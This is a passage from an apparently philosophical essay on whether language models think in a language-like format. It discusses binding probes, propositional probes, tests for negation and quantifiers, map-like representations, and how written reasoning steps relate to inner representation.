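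The original test could not reveal this mistake because no object was in more than one box, so Tang and colleagues wrote new tests. In one, the hat was in Box 3, the instruction was to remove the hat from Box 0, and the question was about Box 3. CodeLlama-13B wrongly left the hat out of its answer in 84% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. In another, two boxes contained pills, and the instruction was to remove the pill from one of them. When asked about the other box, CodeLlama-13B left out the pill in 56% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 27%. When an object was removed and then put into another box, CodeLlama-13B left it out in 62% of cases, but Llama-3.1-70B did so in only 1%.

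This "remove" tag is a little like negation, but it only suppresses a word. To represent that the jar is no longer in Box 2, a model has to negate a proposition about the jar and the box.

### Probes that output propositions

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, used binding to recover whole propositions. From the activations for "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", their method should output WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). It first identifies the names and attributes, then uses the model's binding information to pair them. They trained it on simple template sentences with a fixed set of predicates, and it also worked on the same information rewritten as short stories or translated into Spanish.

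The decoded propositions sometimes remained faithful to the text when the model's answers did not, such as when hidden instructions in the prompt misled the model. This suggests that the model can represent what it has read separately from what it writes. That is relevant to whether such states could be beliefs, since people can also believe one thing and say another.

The probe's output has the form of a logical sentence because the researchers designed it that way. "Nurse" names an occupation, so a probe that detects that "Greg" and "nurse" belong together can supply the predicate WorksAs itself. A harder test would require the probe to distinguish Hired(Greg, Laura) from Hired(Laura, Greg), and researchers would then swap the two roles in the model's activations. If the model's answers changed to match, and the same intervention also worked for "admires" and "owes money to", this would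 be evidence of predicate-argument structure in the model as well as in the probe's output.

In 2025, Prakash and colleagues studied stories in which two characters change the state of objects, sometimes without seeing what the other has done. They found that a language model tags each combination of character, object and state, and looks up the tags when asked what a character believes. This allows the model to represent that Ann thinks the cup is full when it is empty. However, a link between Ann, the cup and "full" need not contain the proposition that the cup is full. To represent that Bob thinks that Ann thinks the cup is full, the model would also have to make this link part of a larger one.

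### Looking for "not", "every" and "if"

These experiments mostly recover simple facts about named things, which maps and record cards can also represent. Finding an internal operator that applies to any proposition would be better evidence for a language of thought. Correct answers about "every" or "if" are not enough to show that a model has one, since it could reach them in many ways.

Finding the grammar of a sentence in the activations is also not enough. Millière and Buckner say there is good evidence that language models represent grammatical structure. But a representation of a sentence's structure need not have that structure itself, just as the written description "a triangle with three equal sides" isn't triangular. A model could represent "everyone" as the subject of the sentence about red shirts without having a belief in the form of a general statement.

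There is at least one promising candidate for a negation operator in sequence models. "Ann has a poodle" implies "Ann has a dog", but with "not" the implication runs the other way, from "Ann does not have a dog" to "Ann does not have a poodle". In 2020, Geiger, Richardson and Potts tested whether models that judge such inferences first compute the relation between the two nouns and then reverse it if the sentences are negative. They concluded that the models partly do this. The reversal is closer to an operator than a tag attached to a representation would be, because it changes the result of another computation in the way negation should. But the test covers only one kind of inference, and a model could reverse implications between sentences without storing any negative beliefs. There is also reason for caution because the truth probes that Herrmann and Levinstein examined performed much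 worse on negated sentences.

*A Implies B* (2024) analyses the circuits that language models use to solve propositional logic problems. Such work can show how a model applies a conditional in its prompt. To show that the model has a reusable representational vehicle for "if", researchers would also have to transfer that vehicle to another subject.

Nesting could also help show whether a model's representations are map-like, since maps are mostly flat. Millière and Buckner describe tests in which standard transformers were almost perfect at using known words in new positions but failed almost completely at nesting phrases more deeply than in training. Later work traced some of these failures to quirks in how the tests encoded the answers, and the models improved considerably once researchers removed those quirks.

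Researchers could adapt Feng and Steinhardt's method for studying binding to quantifiers. They could compute the average difference between the activations for "every key is brass" and "some key is brass", then add it to the activations for "some guest is armed". If the model then concluded that a guest named Ann was armed, and this worked across many subjects, the model would probably have a reusable vehicle for "every". Researchers would also need a control to rule out the possibility that the intervention only makes the model more likely to answer yes.

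### Minds with several formats

Maps are well suited to representing where things are, while sentences can express that someone, somewhere, has a gun. A mind could use both. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues defend the language of thought but accept that it may exist alongside other formats. Their reply to critics, *The language-of-thought hypothesis as a working hypothesis in cognitive science* (2023), uses the plural "language-of-thoughts" for the abstract, symbolic codes they find in many parts of cognition. Finding a map in a network or a brain therefore doesn't count against their view.

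However, anyone who holds a mixed view has to explain how the formats work together. A guard who hears that the woman by the river is armed has to connect the sentence with a place on an inner map. Language models would be a good place to study this, because researchers have found both coordinates for places and binding tags in models of the Llama family. They could tell a model that Ann lives in Oslo and Bob in Rome, swap the tags on the two cities, and ask who lives further north. If the answer changed, they could then shift one city's coordinates to check whether the answer depended on them. If it did, that would show the two kinds of representation working together.

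Some philosophers doubt that the distinction between maps and language is deep enough to matter. Camp cites Johnson (2015) in connection with the worry that asking what makes a representation "propositional" or "pictorial" can seem like a fruitless dispute about terms. The experiments give this doubt some support, since binding tags resemble both the parts of a sentence and the numbers in a map's key. Adding markers for "or", "not" and "every" to a map, with rules for combining them, would also gradually turn it into something like a language. But ordinary maps and sentences differ in what they can express, and this difference isn't just a matter of terms. A thinker who could only use Othello diagrams would need 65 of them to represent that at least one corner is mine.

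In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, Piccinini argues for a language of thought that differs from Fodor's. He calls Fodor's version "classical" because its representations and computations are digital, as in an ordinary computer, and argues that evidence about neurons rules this version out for brains. Defenders often reply that neuroscience only concerns how the brain implements a language of thought. Piccinini answers that a system can follow a procedure only if it has suitable components to carry it out, so evidence about neurons is also evidence about which procedures the brain can follow.

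Piccinini favours a "nonclassical" version of the language of thought, in which some neural representations mirror part of the structure of natural language but are not digital, and the computations respond to more than their grammatical form. He limits this claim to thinking that supports natural language and relies on it. Binding in language models looks rather similar, since the tags vary continuously and accuracy depends on an item's place in the list. But Piccinini also says that any language-like system needs parts that work as subjects and predicates, combinations that work as simple sentences, and combinations of those that work as complex sentences. Binding tags are some evidence that language models meet the first two requirements, but no evidence that they meet the third. His argument against the classical version is about nervous systems, so it doesn't settle what artificial networks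 can do.

### Language as a medium of thought

Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, argues that only AI systems with extensive training on natural language are good at reasoning across subjects, for example by combining facts about places, numbers and people's goals in one inference. His explanation is that language leaves out most details, which makes inference and prediction manageable. Thirty seconds of very low-quality video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, while the whole of *War and Peace* takes up about 3.

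Sentences have the same advantage in the red-shirt example, because they can leave out where the person is and a map cannot. If general reasoning often depends on leaving things out, a mind with only maps would be at a disadvantage even if each map were accurate.

Rothschild's comparison leaves open that language models may succeed because of what people have written about rather than because of the format, since text also records the results of a great deal of human reasoning and most video doesn't. Even if training on language is essential, that doesn't show what format the activations have. A model could turn sentences into layouts, record cards or tags and turn the results back into sentences. Rothschild describes language models as proof that learning a language from text can unlock significant abilities, but he leaves open how far language and human thought have shaped each other.

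### Text that a model writes and rereads

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In a note added in 2026, Rothschild says the arrival of these reasoning models supports his conclusions. Tang and colleagues suggest one reason why writing out steps helps. In CodeLlama-13B, the information linking an object to its box weakens as the instructions go on. If a model writes "Box 1 now contains the peach and the watch", it can use that sentence later instead of going back through all the instructions.

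The written sentence has separate words and a grammar, and it could just as easily contain "every", "not" or "Ann thinks that". It can also meet the usual conditions for a representation, since it carries information about the box and the model can use it to answer. Researchers can test whether the model does use it by changing "peach" to "pin" in the written steps and seeing whether the answer changes. A model might also write steps that don't influence its answer, and then the text would not be a vehicle of its reasoning, even if it looked sensible.

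But such text differs from an inner vehicle because its words get their meanings from public convention and a person can read them without a probe. The model still has to turn the words back into activations before it can use them, so the question of inner format remains. If it mishandles "Remove the hat from Box 0" in a prompt, it may mishandle the same sentence in its own notes.

A model that reasons in writing is most like a person who works through a problem on paper or in inner speech. Piccinini mentions a tradition, going back to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, which holds that people learn a natural language and then think in it. Written reasoning fits that tradition fairly well. It fits Fodor's theory less well, because Fodor introduced the language of thought partly to explain how people can learn and understand a natural language. A model's notes in English can't explain how it learns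 or understands English, because it must already be able to process English to use them.
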